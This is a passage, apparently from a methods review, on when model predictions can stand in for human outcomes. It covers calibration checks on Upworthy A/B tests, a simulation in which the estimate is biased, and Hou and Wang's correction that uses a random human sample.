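| Persson and colleagues | Characteristics and model predictions | The version shown affects people only through what the prediction captures, and μ still holds in the new sample | Human outcomes that differ on average from the calibrated predictions |
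| Kulynych and Asoodeh | Twelve features | None, if three questions define the group | A larger gap for a group that needs more questions or another feature |

The census experiment needs no assumption about outcomes because group membership depends only on the recorded features. Estimating average rent from the same synthetic records would require the Korean study's assumption.

For the A/B tests, Persson and colleagues propose checking, in each arm of past experiments, whether the average human outcome equals the average calibrated prediction. On the Upworthy data, a linear calibration failed because the averages differed by 0.0020, nearly four standard errors. Two calibrations with more flexible forms passed, but with standard errors of 0.0005 the check could easily miss an error of 0.001, which is almost as large as the effect. Passing on old treatments doesn't establish that μ works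 for a new one. In a simulation, the method's estimate of a new treatment's effect was off by 0.14, when the true effect was 0.72, because part of the effect bypassed the model's predictions. Detecting this requires a pilot experiment with real people.

Real answers can also correct the estimate. Hou and Wang describe a method that averages the model's predictions over the population, then adds the average difference between human answers and predictions in a random sample. The result is unbiased however wrong the model is, as long as the predictions were fixed beforehand. In their example, 100 human answers plus predictions for 900 more real people give the same precision as 148 human answers alone.
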